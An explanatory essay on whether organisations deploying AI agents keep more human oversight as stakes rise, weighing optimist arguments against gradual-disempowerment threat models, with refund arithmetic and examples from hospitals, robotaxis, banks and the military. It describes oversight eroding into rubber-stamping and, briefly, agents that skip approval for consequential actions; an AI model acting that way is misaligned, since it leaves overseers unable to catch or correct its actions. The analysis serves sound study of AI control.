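# Whether buyers of AI agents demand more human oversight as the stakes rise

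## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Human oversight is everything people do to approve, watch, correct or stop those actions. Organisations now use agents for work where mistakes range from harmless to very damaging, and people who study AI risk disagree about how much control those organisations will keep. Optimists expect banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators to keep human approval even if nobody requires it, because their mistakes have serious consequences. Sceptics expect competition on speed and cost to erode that caution or reduce approval to a formality.

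An imaginary online shop has an agent that answers customers, issues refunds and can close accounts. The shop's rules follow OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams. OpenAI advises these teams to rate every tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether anyone can reverse the change, what account permissions the tool needs and how much money is involved. High-risk actions then trigger an extra check or go to a person. The shop might rate its agent's actions as follows.

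| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | What the shop allows |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | A customer hears the wrong delivery date | The agent acts alone |
| Refund $20 | The shop loses $20 | The agent acts alone |
| Refund $900 | The shop loses $900 and may not get it back | The agent waits for a supervisor |
| Close an account | A customer loses stored credit and order history | The agent waits for a supervisor |
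| Change a supplier's bank details | A large payment goes to a stranger | The agent has no tool for this |

The shop is the buyer, meaning the organisation or person that adopts an AI system and sets what it may do without asking (often called the "deployer" in law). The supervisor's sign-off on the $900 refund is an approval gate, a point where the system must wait for a human to accept an action before taking it. The shop keeps control of the bank details by withholding the tool, a precaution that a count of approval gates would miss. OpenAI also recommends handing over to a person when the agent keeps failing, for instance when it cannot work out what a customer wants after several attempts. Such a handover depends little on the size of the possible loss and may happen over a $5 voucher.

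Stakes are the harm a wrong action can do, which depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including "blast radius" (from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public), reversibility, and action authority (from read-only access to executing full transactions). A single score of 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so many harmless abilities cannot offset a dangerous one. This rule suits the shop, whose agent mostly handles delivery dates and only occasionally closes an account.

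Such ratings can't fairly test whether riskier agents get more supervision, because the ratings themselves depend partly on oversight. Autonomy is one of the twelve dimensions, and an agent that runs with no real-time oversight falls in the top tier for that reason alone. A fair test needs a measure of stakes that excludes oversight.

A human is commonly said to be "in the loop" if they must approve each decision or action before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in. The shop may well use both, with a supervisor who approves the $900 refund and a team leader who watches a running list of the $20 ones and can pause the agent. The team leader can do more if the action is reversible. She can correct a wrong message to a customer an hour later, but money paid to a fraudster may be gone before she reads the list.

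### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a finer scale with five levels. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and it sorts agents by the role left to the user. The essay illustrates each level with the same request, in which a user asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

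| Level | User's role | How the request proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises on request | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Can comment, pause and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
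| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for a login, an access key or a yes to its chosen report format | Can accept or refuse at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Since the agent's abilities are the same in every row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each step, and a weak one may run by itself on a simple, well-defined task. The dispute between optimists and sceptics depends on something like this being true, because if capability determined autonomy, it would also determine how much oversight each agent got, and buyers would have nothing to choose.

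They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. Withholding the bank-details tool, as one shop does, reduces the agent's agency, whereas adding a supervisor reduces its autonomy, and a shop may do either in response to high stakes.

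Feng and colleagues also consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes, high-expertise work, where an agent's errors do serious damage or the lack of a responsible person could have legal consequences. They call level 4 ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. They therefore recommend what optimists predict, more oversight at higher stakes, but their recommendation is not evidence that buyers follow it.

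The scheme needs adjusting to fit a business, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the shop, that is the customer, whose confirmation that she wants $900 doesn't protect the shop. The relevant overseer is the supervisor. When one agent gives orders to another, the "approver" may be software. The dispute here is about oversight by people, normally people who answer to the buyer.

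The same label can also mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role, so the user is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes a scale that names the AI's role instead. On that scale, a level 2 AI is a "consultant", active only when a human invokes it, and a level 3 AI is a "collaborator" on equal terms. Another scale in the compendium starts from the range of tasks a system can automate and ends with performing all tasks without oversight, so it mixes capability with independence. A buyer's report that its agent is "at level 3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale the buyer used.

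### What the buyer permits, what the agent does and what review changes

If the shop's manager says in a survey that a human oversees refunds, the manager might be describing the shop's written rules, what happens on an ordinary day, or the mistakes that supervisors actually catch, and these can differ widely.

Permitted autonomy is what the buyer's rules and settings allow the agent to do without asking. It is the easiest of the three to find out, from a questionnaire or a configuration file, but buyers do not always choose it deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that, by default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, requires users to approve each action manually, so a firm that has never opened the settings looks as careful as one that debated them and kept the default.

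Exercised autonomy is what the agent actually does without a person involved, and it can be much less than the buyer permits. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, and used its model Claude to group the reasons the agent stopped on its own. In 35% of these cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so a buyer's policy alone will not predict it.

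Anthropic also argues that models could handle more independence than people were giving them at the start of 2026. The research group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are only loosely comparable, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a human, in a setting with no real-world consequences, while its own measures elapsed time, which is shorter when the model is faster.

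Effective oversight is the difference people make to outcomes. One way to measure it is the share of the agent's wrong actions that people stop or correct. Say the shop's agent proposes 1,000 large refunds in a month, 40 of them wrong, and the supervisor approves 998. At best she has stopped two of the 40 mistakes. This is nominal review, meaning human approval that is part of the procedure but rarely changes the outcome. The approval rate alone is not enough to identify it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 998 refunds if only two were wrong. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out independently which refunds were wrong.

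Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, since users who have lost interest approve with less care. An agent also cannot always tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, so it may never submit some of them. They add that an agent that can earn revenue by itself and one that can do so after a simple approval from its user carry similar risks, although they sit at different levels. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses the same concern in its guidance on agents. It wants organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also wants them to audit regularly whether that oversight still works, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

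Oversight can also be effective without a human approving each action. Anthropic holds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring human approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, so its view needs outside support. The distinction is still sound, because a team leader who watches the list and stops a run of bad refunds oversees an agent more effectively than a supervisor who clicks yes 998 times.

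One of Anthropic's figures shows how easily the three are confused. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents, Anthropic reports that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much looser condition than approval before each action. Claude classified the calls, and a manual check found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also miss some oversight, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Correcting for both errors still wouldn't show whether the oversight was effective, because a person could be involved in every one of those calls without changing anything.

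### Three questions inside one

Whether buyers demand more oversight as the stakes rise is really three questions:

- At a given time, do higher-stakes uses get more oversight than lower-stakes ones?
- Where the stakes stay the same, does oversight shrink over the years?
- Where oversight is strong, does it come from the buyer's own interest or from an outside rule?

Optimists tend to compare different uses of agents, while sceptics tend to look at change over time, and both can be right. Let *T* be the refund above which the shop requires approval. It stands in for what economists might call a review threshold, the size of possible loss above which human review is worth its cost to the buyer. Whatever the value of *T*, refunds above it get more oversight than refunds below it, so on any given day oversight rises with the stakes. Now suppose the shop raises *T* from $50 to $500 over two years,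 as the agent proves reliable or as rivals start to pay out faster. A $200 refund no longer needs approval but a $900 refund still does, so comparing refunds on a single day would still show more oversight at higher stakes.

The overall share of decisions that humans approve can also rise while oversight at a given level of stakes falls. For example, the shop might send refunds above $50 to a supervisor in the first year, when they make up 100 of every 1,000 refunds. Two years later, it sells furniture and has raised the threshold to $500, which 200 of every 1,000 refunds exceed. The share of refunds with human approval has doubled from 10% to 20%, but refunds between $50 and $500 no longer get it. Only a comparison at fixed stakes would detect this change. The same can happen in any industry where agents take on higher-stakes work while buyers relax their supervision of the old work.

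Current guidance advises buyers to require more oversight at higher stakes and to relax it over time. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", and gives cancelled orders, large refunds and payments as examples. Under that advice, even the human check on the $900 refund is temporary. Government cyber-security agencies, including those of the United States and Australia, are firmer, judging by *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. They also recommend starting agents on lower-risk tasks and widening their autonomy as security controls mature, but they tell organisations to retain meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, and the summary mentions no point at which that duty ends. The two sets of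 guidance disagree about whether *T*, the threshold for human oversight, should eventually stop rising. For AI risk, this matters more than how sharply oversight increases with the stakes at any given time, because a threshold that keeps rising will eventually leave even the most damaging actions without oversight.

It is harder to observe why buyers require oversight. A bank may have an officer approve each large loan because bad loans cost it money or because a regulator insists, and an outsider would see the same procedure either way. The approval step may also be a vendor's default setting that the buyer had no motive for choosing. Liability makes self-interest and legal pressure harder to separate, since a buyer who fears a lawsuit is protecting an interest that the law created. Distinguishing these causes requires cases where no rule exists, where a rule has recently changed, or where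 buyers do more than the rule requires.

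## The case that buyers demand more oversight as stakes rise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the optimists' case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people and organisations needed that long to adapt. They expect people to stay in control of AI as it spreads, mainly because of market forces.

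Narayanan and Kapoor start by observing that AI has been slow to enter work where mistakes are serious. In an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, because it is hard to predict from testing how a complex model will behave in use. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand road testing.

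They also argue that organisations try a system on less critical work before trusting it with consequential decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. The online shop's manager would not put an agent in charge of refunds if it kept getting delivery dates wrong.

Buyers who skip these steps are likely to lose money. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They therefore predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns instead of making things by hand. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually be about controlling AI or specifying what it should do.

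But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect much of this control to come from approval gates. They think that making a human approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the human either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. Sceptics say the same. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and systems that refer risky or uncertain decisions to a person. They also want each system to have only the access it needs, as when the shop gives its agent no tool for changing bank details. A fall in the number of human approvals would not refute their view if these other controls grew stronger.

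Others share parts of this view, mostly the part about slow adoption. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has taken up the idea that the pace of technological change depends more on adoption than on innovation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought about AI this way, but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. This is the closest they come to testimony from buyers. They don't say how many people they spoke to, and people who discuss an essay with its authors are probably more likely than most to agree with it.

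The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI rapidly surpassing humans, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the magazine Asterisk. Until AI can do virtually everything that top humans can, both groups expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough. So they expect oversight of a given task to loosen as trust grows. They think that in 2029 AI may still be unfit for settings that demand very high reliability, and they agree that current AI should not control critical systems by itself.

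### The buyer's calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor offer no formula for how much oversight a buyer will want, but simple arithmetic can represent the self-interest they rely on. Suppose the shop is deciding whether a supervisor should check a refund before the agent pays it. Let *p* be the chance that the refund is wrong, *d* the share of wrong refunds that the supervisor catches, *L* the shop's loss on a wrong refund, and *c* the cost of the check, including the delay. The check saves the shop *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

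p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the review threshold, L*:

L* = c / (p × d)

If 1% of refunds are wrong, the supervisor catches 80% of those and each check costs $2, the threshold is 2 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $250. Checking 1,000 refunds costs $2,000 and catches eight of the 10 wrong ones, which works out to $250 per error caught.

| Size of each refund | Loss avoided by checking 1,000 refunds | Cost of the checks | Does checking pay? |
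|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $160 | $2,000 | No |
| $250 | $2,000 | $2,000 | It breaks even |
| $900 | $7,200 | $2,000 | Yes |

The shop checks large refunds because it would lose more on them, so it would do this even without ethical concerns or regulation. The same reasoning supports closer checks as the amounts grow. If a second supervisor, also at $2 a check, caught 80% of the mistakes that the first one misses, the share of mistakes caught would rise by 16 percentage points, and the second check would save more than it costs only on refunds above $1,250. A buyer who follows this arithmetic will have no checks on small actions, one on larger ones and two on the largest.

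The prediction assumes that large actions are about as likely to go wrong as small ones and cost about as much to check. If a $900 refund cost 45 times as much to check as a $20 refund, the shop would have no more reason to check the larger one. The sceptics' case depends largely on *p* and *c* falling over time. Real reviewers may also catch far fewer than 80% of mistakes.

The shop may also not know *p*. If it believes that 0.1% of refunds are wrong when the true figure is 1%, it will set its threshold at $2,500 and stop checking refunds between $250 and $2,500, even though they are worth checking. A clean record is weak reassurance, since an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 in a row without a mistake.

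Estimating *p* is harder still when failures are rare and severe. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even 100 flawless rides reveal little about a self-driving car. A car's record with a safety driver ready to take over does not necessarily predict its record without one. An operator therefore has to remove the human on a large scale before it can be confident that doing so was safe, which is a problem for the idea of trusting systems step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor have worked on part of this problem in a paper they co-wrote, which, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

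The formula also handles rare, very large losses badly. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 both cost $10 on average, so the formula treats them alike. But the shop could survive losing $10,000 and not $10 million, so it has reason to check more than the formula implies. In practice, the shop may check less, because it has never seen a $10 million mistake and has nothing to base an estimate on.

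Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are personal judgements and a poor basis for policy, because no comparable past events or precise models exist from which to calculate the probability. If they are right, a buyer can't calculate the value of review for the worst outcomes either. The AI Futures Project objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. A buyer who leaves a risk out of the calculation because its probability is unknown makes this mistake.

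Finally, the formula covers one action at a time, but an agent can repeat the same error thousands of times. If the shop's agent misreads a new returns policy, it might pay 5,000 wrong refunds of $20 each, a total loss of $100,000. No supervisor would see any of them because each is far below the $250 threshold. A daily limit on total refunds would stop this at a lower cost than an approval gate. Here the arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for other kinds of control, but only if the buyer considers actions in bulk.

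### Evidence from hospitals and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but did far worse in hospitals, where it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the test data it could "predict" cases that a doctor had already recognised.

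Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why safety slows the spread of complex models. The failure is weaker evidence that buyers are cautious, because hospitals adopted the tool before they knew how badly it worked. They did have doctors check its alerts before treating patients. But checking alerts could not reveal patients the tool had missed, and doctors had to find them by other means. An approval gate has the same weakness, because it only catches errors in actions the system proposes.

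The two camps also disagree about how cautious medicine is about AI now. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and says this use mostly bypassed institutions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures are so far apart that the two surveys probably measured different things.

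Neither figure shows doctors handing over decisions. The AI Futures Project's example is a doctor who types in a treatment plan, asks whether the AI sees any warning signs, and still decides what to do. This fits the optimists' view, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals, which often had no part in setting the terms. The guide also attributes doctors' restraint to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. Those are largely external rules, so doctors' caution doesn't show what buyers would do without them.

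Self-driving cars come closer to a direct test. The companies decide when a car may drive without a human, so they count as buyers here even though they also build the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four:

- Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and deployed its cars conservatively. It had the best safety results.
- Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse results. When they wrote, it was about to shut down.
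- Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it.
- Tesla was also aggressive, and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They left its outcome open.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety was strongly correlated with commercial success and helped cause it. Four companies are too few to establish this, and their reputations depend partly on their results, since a company whose cars crash is likely to become known as careless. The role of regulators is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played a "small but helpful role", yet they also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. The Cruise case shows that carelessness can ruin a company when a regulator is able to take it off the road, but not whether customers or investors would have punished Cruise without a regulator.

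Tesla has since become a harder case for them, because it is more aggressive than Waymo and the market has not driven it out. By December 2026 it claimed 10 million autonomous miles and had more than 1,300 robotaxis, as Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, though it was unclear whether the mileage included supervised driving. In Texas, the official registry listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymos on 10 November, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size*. Waymo was still well ahead nationally, driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

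Tesla's use of safety drivers also varies by state. Understanding Robots found that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California had safety drivers, whereas Kothari notes that the vast majority of Tesla's fleet operates in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions. A crash does as much harm in Texas as in California, so a difference in stakes can't explain why Tesla keeps a human in every Californian car while expanding driverless service elsewhere. The law is the most likely explanation, though Tesla may have other reasons. Still, Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars, which suggests that even an aggressive company may start with human oversight and remove it in stages.

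Waymo's caution has been uneven. It paused service in San Antonio after a car drove into floodwater and later updated its software, according to KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026). But when its cars illegally passed school buses, it issued a recall and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It said its software fixes were sufficient. The problem continued in January 2026, when, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, a person in Michigan whom Waymo had available to consult answered "No" to a prompt from a car, which then passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out.

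Waymo's success also came from removing the human driver. It took longer to do this than its rivals and perhaps did it better, but it still put cars with nobody at the wheel into ordinary traffic, where a mistake can kill. If caution won in this industry, the winner was the company that reduced human control most carefully, not one that kept it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by cutting safety. Their examples are American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation, where firms could pass the costs of accidents on to other people, and where customers and workers struggled to judge how safe a firm was. In the shop's calculation, *L* counts only the shop's own loss, so harm to anyone else gives it no reason to check. They argue that regulation ends this kind of competition by making firms bear these costs,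 and that it should do the same for AI wherever market forces are too weak.

Social media is their example of an industry where caution did not prevail. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the contrast with transport partly by how easily people can trace harm to a product. A crash quickly damages a car company's reputation, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to their users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. They therefore predict that higher stakes will bring more oversight only where the harm can be traced to the buyer and the buyer bears the consequences.

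They also say that regulation, such as American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, often enforces the slow adoption they describe. Much of their evidence would therefore look the same if buyers were cautious only because the law required it. They claim to have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks even where there was no regulation. That would be evidence that buyers are cautious by choice, but they don't examine any such case in detail.

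Some risks fall outside the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. They also acknowledge that a very large company might do catastrophic damage before its carelessness put it out of business. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. These exceptions matter a great deal to critics such as the AI Futures Project, which expects the most important users of AI to be the military, governments and the AI companies themselves. Caution among buyers such as hospitals would do little to restrain any of them.

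Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. Their view has already changed in one respect since the original essay. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, but agreed that evidence was mounting that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help on certain kinds of tasks. This doesn't contradict what they say about high-stakes work, because building a demonstration operating system puts nobody in danger, but it does weaken one of the barriers they relied on. When agents couldn't work for long without getting stuck, even incautious buyers had to keep people involved. As that limit recedes, oversight depends more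 on the buyers' own caution.

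## The case that competition on speed and cost loosens oversight

Sceptics accept that buyers may be cautious when they first adopt agents, but doubt that this caution can survive competition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize it, because organisations that hand decisions to AI will outperform those that don't. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete at all.

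*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that stops overseeing its AI. Staff check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency." The company then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can pursue those goals.

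As the online shop's agent got cheaper and made fewer mistakes, the supervisor's checks would become the largest remaining cost and the main reason customers waited. A rival would then check only its largest refunds and pay the rest within seconds, and the shop would lose customers until it did the same.

Hendrycks calls this kind of process natural selection, which requires only that variants differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. He applies the idea to AI systems, but it also fits the rules that buyers set for them. Shops have different rules, copy the ones that seem to work, and can grow faster if their costs are lower. Oversight could therefore loosen across an industry even if no shop changed its rules, because the stricter shops would shrink or close.

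The change might also be hard to reverse because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, firms have less reason to train people in a kind of work once they expect AI to take it over. If the shop stopped training refund supervisors and later wanted them back, its checks would probably cost more and catch less than before.

### How the review threshold rises

The review threshold, L* = c / (p × d), illustrates the sceptics' argument. It was $250 when 1% of refunds were wrong. If the agent improves so that only 0.1% are wrong, while each check still costs $2 and the supervisor still catches 80% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.001 × 0.8), or $2,500, and the $900 refund no longer needs a supervisor.

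Competition can raise the cost of a check, c. Suppose each check makes the customer wait a day. If every shop does this, none loses business over it. But once a rival pays immediately, perhaps one in 20 waiting customers leaves, each of whom would have brought the shop $160 in future profit. The delay then costs the shop 0.05 × $160, or $8 per check, and c rises from $2 to $10.

| Review threshold | Each check costs $2 | Each check costs $10, including lost customers |
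|---|---|---|
| 1% of refunds are wrong | $250 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% of refunds are wrong | $2,500 | $12,500 |

In all four cases, larger refunds get more oversight than smaller ones. But a shop with a $12,500 threshold may never make a refund that large, so its approval rule might never be used.

A rise in the threshold is less worrying when better agents cause it than when faster rivals do. Just below the threshold, an unchecked refund costs the shop p × L* on average, which equals c / d. With $2 checks, that comes to $2.50, whether the agent is wrong once in 100 refunds or once in 1,000. So when reliability alone raises the threshold, the shop exchanges frequent small losses for rare large ones. When a rival's speed raises c to $10, the average loss rises to $12.50, which the shop accepts to keep its customers. Even if the agent's error rate stays at 1%, the rival's speed is enough to make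 the shop stop checking the $900 refund.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, says these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, p would stop falling and one source of pressure on the threshold would disappear, but rivals could still compete by cutting delays.

Competition might also favour careful firms, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it did with self-driving cars. Hendrycks grants that there is some economic incentive for safety but thinks the desire for performance outweighs it. His evidence is that developers abandoned programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, for systems that perform better but are harder to understand. Developers' choices about how to build AI are only indirect evidence of how buyers will supervise it.

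A careless firm may also undercut careful ones for years before it suffers a loss. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by dropping human review but takes on a 2% annual risk of losing $100 million. That risk costs it $2 million a year on average, twice what it saves. But the firm has about an 82% chance of going ten years without the loss, and in that time it can charge less than competitors that kept human review.

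### When actions outnumber reviewers

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to do work on a scale that is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee." Suppose the shop has grown into a marketplace whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Each check takes three minutes and costs $2 at $40 an hour. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on checks can do 140, so checking every action would take 72 reviewers. The marketplace employs two and sends them only the riskiest 2% of actions, or 200 a day.

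If the agent's workload then grows to 100,000 actions a day, the riskiest 2% will be 2,000 actions. The shop could hire 13 more reviewers, keep the same two and have them check only 280 actions (0.28% of the total), or have those two approve all 2,000 at about 25 seconds per action. The last choice might make the review nominal, but an outsider would find it the hardest to detect because the rules would be the same and a person would still approve the same share of actions.

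The shop doesn't have to choose either of the weaker options as it grows. If each check still saves more than it costs, 15 reviewers are as good an investment for the larger business as two were for the smaller one. Volume limits review more when qualified reviewers are scarce or the agent acts faster than anyone can read. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they note that engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole system.

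### What review costs a bank

In the Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that requiring human approval too broadly can undo the efficiency that automation is meant to bring. Pan cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's customer-service agent.

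The original, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, gives the same percentages, but they cover only costs that vary with use. These are mainly the cost of staff time for oversight and the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Tokens made up 20 to 25% of these variable costs. McKinsey treats the cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent as fixed costs and excludes them. It describes no sample or method for the percentages, so they are better read as a consultant's estimate than as a survey result.

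Another of McKinsey's examples shows roughly how much the fixed costs matter. Using an agent to sign up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000. If that $5,000 is all variable cost, and 70 to 75% of it pays for oversight, then oversight makes up 23 to 38% of the total cost for 2,500 customers and 35 to 50% for 5,000. The share rises because the cost of review grows while the fixed costs stay the same, as sceptics would expect when agents do more work.

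A high share of spending on oversight doesn't necessarily mean a lot of checking. If a bank spends $3 on oversight for every $1 on tokens, oversight is 75% of the total. If the price of tokens halves, the share rises to 86% even though the bank does no more checking than before.

McKinsey also estimates that agents could cut the full cost of opening a bank account from between $50 and $150 per customer to between $10 and $30. Two to four teams of people would still provide oversight, and McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agents' runs in this kind of work. A bank would therefore save $40 to $120 per customer while keeping human review, and removing that review could save only part of the remaining $10 to $30. So the pressure to adopt agents is much stronger than the pressure to remove human review. Once every bank has adopted agents, though, that review is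 one of the few large costs left to cut.

McKinsey advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions that need a person and to simplify costly reviews. It expects predictable work with few compliance requirements to need less oversight as agents become more reliable. Pan would keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients. Both advise buyers to concentrate review on a smaller number of high-stakes actions, as the threshold model predicts, but neither shows that banks have followed this advice.

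### Military buyers

Armed forces are the hardest case for the view that buyers demand more oversight as the stakes rise, because they make some of the highest-stakes decisions and have the most to lose by being slow. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on humans for defence to fall behind those that give more power to AI. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they make them more autonomous, but are certain to be defeated if they don't. Such leaders might rationally take the risk, even if losing control could kill everyone.

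The shop's calculation was based on the assumption that checking a large refund costs about as much as checking a small one. In a war, waiting for approval may do the most harm in the decisions where a mistake would be worst. If the harm from waiting (c) grows as fast as the harm from a mistake (L), higher stakes give a commander no additional reason to wait for human approval.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The weapons must also pass rigorous tests under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and Breaking Defense reported that an official said at its release that it did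 not prohibit any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for repeating ambiguous wording from 2012 instead of clarifying it.

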